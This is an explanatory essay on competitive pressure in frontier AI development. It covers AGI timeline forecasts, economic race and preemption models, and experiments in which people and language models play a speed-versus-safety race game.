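# Competitive Pressure in AI Development and the Case for Hedging by States and Companies

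## What are an AI race and a hedge, and why is the timing uncertain?

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the governments behind them, often justify moving fast by saying that a rival will build stronger AI first if they slow down. The argument concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. That work requires compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. Compute is expensive and slow to build, so developers have to commit to it well before anyone knows what the next models will be able to do.

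A race is a competition in which each side gains from arriving earlier than its rivals, whatever the date. A side that finishes in 2040 wins if everyone else finishes in 2041. A company that hurries only because customers will pay for a better product next year isn't racing in this sense, though it may look the same from outside. People use the word loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no single definition of it, and its editors cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

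A hedge is a choice that gives up some gain in the expected future to limit losses in others. Suppose a traveler whose meeting should end at four can buy a ticket for the 4:30 train for $40 or a ticket good on any train for $60. If the meeting ends on time, a traveler with the flexible ticket has spent an extra $20. If it runs over and the traveler misses the 4:30, a traveler with the cheaper ticket has to buy another at the station for $120. The flexible ticket works without a good prediction of when the meeting will end, which makes hedging appealing when the timing of an event is uncertain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND proposal for the United States to hedge in this way, by spending money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go.

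In most discussions of an AI race, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Neither has an agreed test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term", though his company's stated mission is to make it benefit everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records three different definitions from speakers at one Washington meeting: a supply of mental labor limited only by compute, a machine for mass deception, and a system that speeds up AI research itself. A government could easily see one of these arrive before the others.

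Changing the definition of AGI can shift a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### Who is competing

In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI also builds frontier models. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic can't, and have relied on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Google therefore owns part of a competitor, and the developers are less separate than the word "race" suggests.

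Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among China's leading developers, and they let anyone download many of their models. Participants at the Washington meeting thought that the Chinese government puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on a single breakthrough.

The US government's strongest lever is the supply of chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. In late November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened rules meant to keep Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. The controls matter, but some chips still get past them. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's running archive of AI news, records the halt in shipments alongside a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips not approved for export to China had turned up in at least two data centers linked to a blacklisted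 company.

### Why the date matters

A chip plant takes years to build, and a power station can too. A large data center needs both chips and power on the day it opens. Whoever orders these things has to guess what AI will be doing when they are ready. In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers for its national laboratories, one of them with 100,000 Nvidia processors, and expected some to be running quickly, as soon as 2026, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University.

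Over roughly the same period, well-known forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved a long way. Early in 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's researchers, which is harder than replacing its programmers, would likely arrive in 2027. By then, a large data center ordered on the basis of the early 2026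 forecast might still have been under construction.

A company loses money if it builds computing capacity too early or too late. If it builds for 2028 but customers don't arrive until 2035, it spends years paying for chips that are going out of date, and if it builds for 2035 but customers arrive in 2028, it has no chips to run the models on.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Much of the autumn's alarm followed from the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues consider an AI researcher superhuman if the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them think such an AI will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

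Their biggest piece of evidence came from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, and tracked a score that combines the results of many tests. 凤凰网 (ifeng), a Chinese news site, reports the figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this fits the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% even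 in their most aggressive model.

They projected the estimate forward in several ways. Extending the trend in AI's judgment about which research to pursue gave July or September 2027. Extending what engineers say about how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These results differ by more than a year, even though the same people produced them from much the same evidence.

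Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, also points to 2027 in The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026). Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all already predicted AGI within five years.

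Experts outside this circle have tended to give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it comes, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

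Some of that gap comes from the wording of the panel's question. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The forecast is for the year when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. An AI that does research inside one company and isn't for sale would not count. In principle, the 2027 and 2050 dates could therefore both be right, though I doubt many people on either side would accept that.

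Forecasters who predicted faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters had predicted some of the slowest progress, AI experts did better but still predicted too little, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open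 problems.

Still, a computer or a referee can check answers in mathematics, and the same is true of most of the tests in METR's score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured progress toward automating AI research but has no evidence in its report on the step from there to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may depend on data from other fields, which are slow to collect. This seems right, and it means the forecast of an automated AI researcher is better supported than the forecast of superintelligence.

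Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, but thinks it is a mistake to give superintelligence no real chance of arriving that year. Some scholars reject the whole framing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace it to 1990s science fiction and call its survival a scandal.

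### Capability, payoff and recognition

A forecast of AI timing can refer to several events. For anyone with money or security at stake, it helps to distinguish when a capability exists from when it earns money or yields power, and to ask whether anyone will recognize these events as they happen.

The benefits of an AI capability can arrive years after the capability itself. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They don't treat this delay as fixed, and want to know how much faster testing could become. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal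 Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

So far the evidence on AI's economic payoff is mixed. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, exceeding the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. But Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment. AI can apparently earn its developers large revenues before it changes much of the economy, so a developer and a finance ministry could reasonably plan for different dates.

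It is harder to predict when AI will bring power than when it will bring revenue. Participants at the Federation's meeting thought that early adopters might build up advantages in research and decision-making. But in the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival.

Plans most often leave out how to recognize that advanced AI abilities have arrived. Speakers in the Federation of American Scientists report say these abilities are likely to arrive unevenly and piecemeal, and Mowshowitz observes that self-improving AI will not begin at a single identifiable moment. For example, the speed-up at Anthropic began around October 2025, but METR published its estimate in November 2026, after weeks of access that few outsiders get. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change.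 As 凤凰网 points out, the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this, so a rival company or foreign government has to trust METR's judgment or spy to check it.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the RAND collection, thinks the main danger in a race is a long, unclear period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology rather than on its actual state. A government might therefore speed up, or even attack, in response to a breakthrough that never happened, or fail to notice a real one.

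Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Few companies or governments could pass both tests today. Whether they can risk trying depends on whether fear of rivals actually makes developers and states go faster than they otherwise would, and on what a government or company should do when it cannot know the date.

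## Why does a prize for finishing first make every competitor go faster?

Economists model this rivalry as a contest, in which competitors spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, or their share of it. In the simplest version, a competitor's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth 100. If each spends 1, they split the market and each keeps 49 after costs. But a company that expects its rival to spend 1 does better by spending 9, since it then takes 90% of the market and keeps 81. The rival's best reply to 9 is to spend 21, the best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and spending settles at 25 each, where neither company can gain by changing its own spending. They still split the market evenly, but each now keeps 25 instead of 49.

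The same reasoning works for any number of equal rivals. Call the prize V, one company's spending x and everyone's total spending X. The company receives Vx/X and pays x. One more unit of spending brings in about V(X − x)/X² of extra prize, and the company stops when that falls to 1, which is what the unit costs. With n identical rivals, X equals nx, so the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and each rival spends V(n − 1)/n². For a prize of 100 this gives:

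| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

This supports only part of the usual account of races. Rivals do spend more than they would if they could all agree to hold back, and their total spending uses up more of the prize's value as more rivals join. But when a third company enters, the first two each spend slightly less, because each expects a smaller share of the prize.

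The formula leaves out a lot. The prize stays the same size however much the companies spend, though real AI spending also produces better products. Every company knows what the prize is worth and competes equally well. The model doesn't include time, so it can describe heavier spending but not earlier release. Most importantly for AI, spending in the model harms only the companies that pay for it.

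### Buying speed with safety

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a working AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

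Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), and if that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. So teams take more risks when there are more of them and when they dislike each other more. They take fewer risks when µ is large, because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

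Surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster in this model. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everything. A team that learns it is weak cuts its safety to stay in contention. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety until the rival no longer gains by trying to overtake. METR's November estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is roughly this kind of information. In this model, it would do the most harm if a competitor were nearly level.

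Secrecy does not always reduce the risk. When enmity is lower and skill counts for little, two teams can run a higher risk if each knows only its own capability than if capabilities are public. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In a more recent model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

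Extra teams nearly always increase the risk. In the no-information example, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60%. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field is then less likely to have a weak, reckless winner. Reducing enmity always helps. Halving it between the two fully informed teams in the example would cut their risk from 42% to 23%.

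Teams in this model give up safety to go faster, but they have no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a budget. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but takes longer. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

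They also find a critical number of firms, above which companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's short explanation, in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), is "Because other firms are racing." Staying in the race can be rational because dropping out can be worse. Suppose five companies compete for a prize of 100, there is a 60% chance that the race ends in a disaster, and every company loses 100 in a disaster whether or not it took part. Even a company certain to win would expect 40 − 60 = −20. A company with a one-in-five chance of winning expects 8 − 60 = −52, but if it drops out and the others carry on as before, it expects −60. It therefore does better by staying in, unless its departure would bring the chance of disaster below 52%.

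In the simplest contest, a company that doesn't like its prospects can leave and lose nothing, but leaving this one protects it from very little. This helps explain why the head of an AI company might warn about catastrophe, ask for regulation and order more chips in the same month without lying. It doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere, since one who only wanted the prize would order the chips too.

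In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, UChicago Harris reports, extra resources may improve safety because companies can afford to spend on both speed and safety. Restricting chips in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI more dangerous when it arrives, even though it would arrive later.

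### How much of the speed comes from the prize

These models show the direction of the competitive pressure but not its size, which Gan (2026) tries to estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins with the automated coder and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to put into research on stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and reaching the end of the takeoff period earlier improves a company's odds. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

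How fast the companies go depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, the amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. Hazard adds up over time. Small amounts are close to ordinary probabilities, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Delay lowers hazard because safety research continues, so people know more about controlling each new model by the time it arrives. It also raises hazard because the world spends longer with every dangerous model already in use. In the baseline the first effect is bigger, and a month of delay is worth more the faster the companies are going. They slow down until the benefit of another month no longer justifies what they lose by waiting.

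When a common rule sets the same research share for all three companies, they lose very little by taking another month. One of them gets the prize no matter when they finish, so the only loss is from being paid later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. The companies therefore keep slowing until one more month removes only 0.25% of hazard.

A company deciding alone loses the same 0.25% to discounting when it delays by a month. The delay also lowers its odds of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected earnings, for a total loss of 2.75%. But its speed endangers three companies, including itself, and it counts only its own third of the harm. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if that reduces the danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this threshold, the uncounted harm to the others (the hazard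 externality) for 0.50, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

With N companies and a monthly discount rate r, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, set at one half, and κ is how sharply the odds respond to a head start. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

A hurdle of 8.3% is about 33 times as high as one of 0.25%. The table gives Gan's results, except for the 37 months, which follows from the model's formula for arrival dates.

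| Three companies | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger the prize for speed causes depends on whether it is removed before or after companies are made to count all the harm. Removing the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company counts all the harm first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's share of the gap averages 65% over the two orders. The two forces multiply each other because a company that ignores two-thirds of the harm will act on every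 private reason to hurry as if it were three times as strong.

The contest's large share also follows partly from an assumption. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, then chooses the value of κ that makes them do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't. At a discount rate of 12% a year, which wouldn't be strange for a risky technology company, those two would account for 3 of the 8.3 points rather than 0.75, and the contest's share would be correspondingly smaller. The exercise does show that patient companies facing this much danger wouldn't race this fast without some further reason, and a prize for arriving first is an obvious candidate.

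Unlike in the simple contest, an additional competitor here can make each of the others go faster. With two companies, each puts 11% of its compute into research. With three, each puts in 50%, and with four or five, each reaches the 95% ceiling. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own full danger to the total, the contest's part of the hurdle peaks at three companies, and each may slow down a little as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates. The claim that more competitors mean more danger therefore holds more widely than the claim that each competitor goes faster.

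Safety work loses some of its effect in a race. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most that the new safety share allows. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety effort under a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in this model it doesn't change the incentive to race.

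One company acting alone achieves little. If it cuts its research share to the tiny level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as if the rule bound all three. If the company makes a smaller cut, to 5%, its rivals go down only to 44%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since their model implies that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, a small cut by one company can make rivals slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving company gets anyway. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two responses, so a small cut doesn't change what rivals do.

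If companies were fully open source and published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each company's research would also advance the frontier they all share, and each would take into account all the danger it added. They would slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule. Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals who can see each other's position take more risks, but here the companies share the capabilities themselves, so no one has a lead to protect. Real open releases don't work this way. They come late, companies keep their best work private, and foreign competitors can read what domestic ones publish. Even a short delay in publishing brings back part of the contest.

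All these figures describe an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes many of the other inputs. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap if done first but only 20% if done second. The average is 44%, so in that case the hazard externality matters more than the contest.

When the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, the calibration breaks down, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push companies past 50% research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance at 5–10%, though those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make the chance higher. Anyone who thinks the chance is below the 11.8% threshold should expect companies to go fast even without a prize for finishing first.

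The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50% research a stable choice. Some of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts are for 9 months. With a takeoff that short and κ at its baseline value, companies race at the 95% ceiling. The model has other gaps that matter for real companies. Each company in it fixes its research share at the start, so it can't react to falling behind, and it earns nothing from customers along the way. The 69 months also don't represent the best pace for society, since the common rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's gains and losses.

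### People and language models in the same race

The companies in these models calculate perfectly, which people don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play, in pairs, as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice a step and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. Each player earned 2 points if both were unsafe and 1 if both were safe. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

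Winners then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect about 61 points each with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. The 10% group therefore had no real dilemma, since two unsafe players could expect slightly more points than two safe ones, but the other two groups did. Even with the 90% maximum, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it, which raises the player's expected score from 59 to about 99.

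The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, and 2,888 decisions after the first round. Participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time with the 10% maximum, 55.8% with 60% and 56.4% with 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. They had also predicted that a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect their decisions, but found no clear sign that it did.

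The researchers added the 10% group later. Its players played less safely than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference isn't statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. After a rival chose unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after a safe choice, depending on the regression. This is the study's best evidence for competitive pressure, though it came from an exploratory analysis. The effect is also weaker in a regression that accounts for how reckless each pair was overall. There, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying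 may therefore reflect reckless players being paired by chance.

The fear of falling behind in the paper's title may well be real, but the experiment's evidence for it is even weaker. In one full regression, each further step behind is associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice, but only when both players had just chosen safely, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It isn't significant without an adjustment for players' first-round choices. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead look, if anything, slightly less safe. Unsafe choices also move players forward faster, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

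The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. The risk fell only on the winner who had taken it, so the game leaves out Gan's hazard externality, the harm to everybody else. People might be more careful, or less careful, with others' lives than with their own £2.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds. The models' rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The human rate was 56%, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%, but that model played differently from the humans. When the games were sorted into eleven common patterns of play, the human games included all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games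 fitted none of them. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's games followed one of three cautious patterns.

At its main setting, a rebuilt version of the human study's game-theory benchmark predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the maximum risk rises across three levels. People barely changed their behavior between them. Claude Opus 5 matched the prediction at the lowest risk, where nearly all its choices were unsafe, and at the highest, where almost none were.

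Telling a model to play a more risk-loving executive affected its choices far more than most features of the game did. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company used AI agents to help plan its strategy, a sentence in their instructions could affect their recommendations more than the competition does.

Adding companies had no consistent effect. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 16%, 27% and 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The models also may not have fully understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated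 the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Such games are useful mainly for checking the logic of arguments about real companies. They show that people will often take a private risk, even a large one, to get ahead, and they suggest that one player's recklessness encourages another's. They can't show how much a rival's progress shortens safety testing at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where boards, lawyers and engineers take part in decisions and an unsafe product can bring lawsuits and lose customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes the same limit in race models generally, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

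The designers also decided that being unsafe would bring a greater reward in every round, whatever the rival did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real competition over AGI has this structure, partly because one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. Companies may still act as if it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second leads rivals to undervalue waiting. Testing whether this fear drives actual companies requires evidence from their budgets and release dates.

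## Why do competitors not wait until the risks are clearer?

A developer that can't tell whether its next system will be safe has an obvious reason to wait. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out an economic theory of such decisions. Many investments are irreversible. For example, once a company has built a steel plant, it can't turn it into anything else. A company that can postpone such an investment may gain by waiting for better information, and economists call this gain the option value of waiting.

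Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a widget factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, even though the company gives up the first year's sales and has a 50% chance of never building.

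Waiting isn't always the better choice. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the protection against a low price. Pindyck also notes that a company may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one company. Suppose that building now would keep the competitor out for good, and that waiting risks losing the whole market. Waiting is then worth $386 multiplied by the chance that the competitor stays away, so the company should build now if the competitor has more than a 22% chance of arriving within the year.

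Even so, rivals for a single prize sometimes both hold back. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start research toward the same patent, whose value fluctuates randomly. Once a firm starts, it has a constant chance of making the discovery at any moment, and only the first to succeed gets the patent. The firm that starts first gains a head start but also gives its rival less reason to wait, since the patent may soon be gone. The rival therefore starts sooner, which shrinks the head start. If both firms foresee this, they may delay research until the patent is worth much more. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end and the sprint begins.

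Two firms competing for a patent can wait even longer than a firm with no competitor. This is more likely when the patent's value is volatile and research takes a long time to pay off. When discovery comes quickly, the first firm to start usually wins, so waiting is too risky. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and the patent's value has a volatility of 20% a year and no expected growth. In the extreme case where discovery is almost immediate, Weeds's formulas imply that a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth twice the cost of the research. With a rival, the first firm starts as soon as the patent's value equals the cost, so competition eliminates the option value of waiting.

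AI companies that expect a large training run to produce a breakthrough within months are probably closer to the fast case. Fear can also start a race in the slow case. Whenever Weeds's firms could both hold back, there is another equilibrium in which one starts early only because it thinks the other is about to, even though both would do better by waiting.

### A disaster that hits everyone

In these models, a failed project costs the investor its stake and hurts nobody else. David Tan, a finance researcher, drops that assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players, such as the United States and China, each decide when to deploy AGI. If the AGI is safe, the first to deploy (the leader) takes nearly all of the prize. If it isn't, the leader and the follower suffer the same loss, even though the follower deployed nothing.

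Ignoring the cost of deployment for now, suppose the AGI has a 0.7 chance of being safe, the leader's prize is 100, and the follower's is 5.

| Shared loss | Leader expects | Follower expects | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | −56.5 | 66.5 |
| 400 | −50 | −116.5 | 66.5 |

With a shared loss of 200, the leader expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, and the follower expects 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 200 = −56.5. Doubling the loss lowers both payoffs by another 60, so the gap stays at 66.5. A player who is sure that the rival will deploy faces the 30% risk either way, so its choice depends only on the two prizes.

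Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike expects to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has not to start one. In the AGI model, a player that holds back can't expect the same safety.

The model has two thresholds for the total prize, V. The follower's share of the prize is S, the chance of safety is p, the leader's cost of deploying is I and the shared loss is D. Going first is better than going second once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), the preemption threshold. The leader expects a net gain only once V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p), the survival threshold. Between the two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each player deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying.

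The preemption threshold is about 14 if deployment costs 10, the follower gets nothing, and the chance of safety is still 0.7. With these values, the survival threshold is 100 for a shared loss of 200, and 186 for a loss of 400. In this model, a worse disaster therefore doesn't bring deployment forward, but it makes deployment irrational for a wider range of prizes.

The region exists under very mild conditions. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, calculates that the shared loss D must exceed IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)). This condition follows from the two thresholds, unlike the one in Tan's paper. If the follower's share S is 5% and the other numbers are unchanged, any shared loss above about 2 is enough.

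In *Nuclear fallacy*, a version for general readers published by the Lowy Institute, Tan says Washington and Beijing are now in the suicide region. The longer paper cites as evidence that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. That fits the model, but it would also fit if the people in charge didn't believe the warnings.

The shared loss from a disaster no longer cancels out when a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it gives its own system a 0.7 chance of being safe and the rival's only 0.6, the gain from going first rises to 87 with a shared loss of 200 and to 107 with a loss of 400. A player with this belief therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it thinks a disaster would be. Tan attributes the belief to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified competing by saying that somebody less careful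 might win. But a player who gave its own system a 0.7 chance and the rival's 0.8 would rather let the rival go first once the shared loss passed 660.

### Charging the leader, or paying the follower

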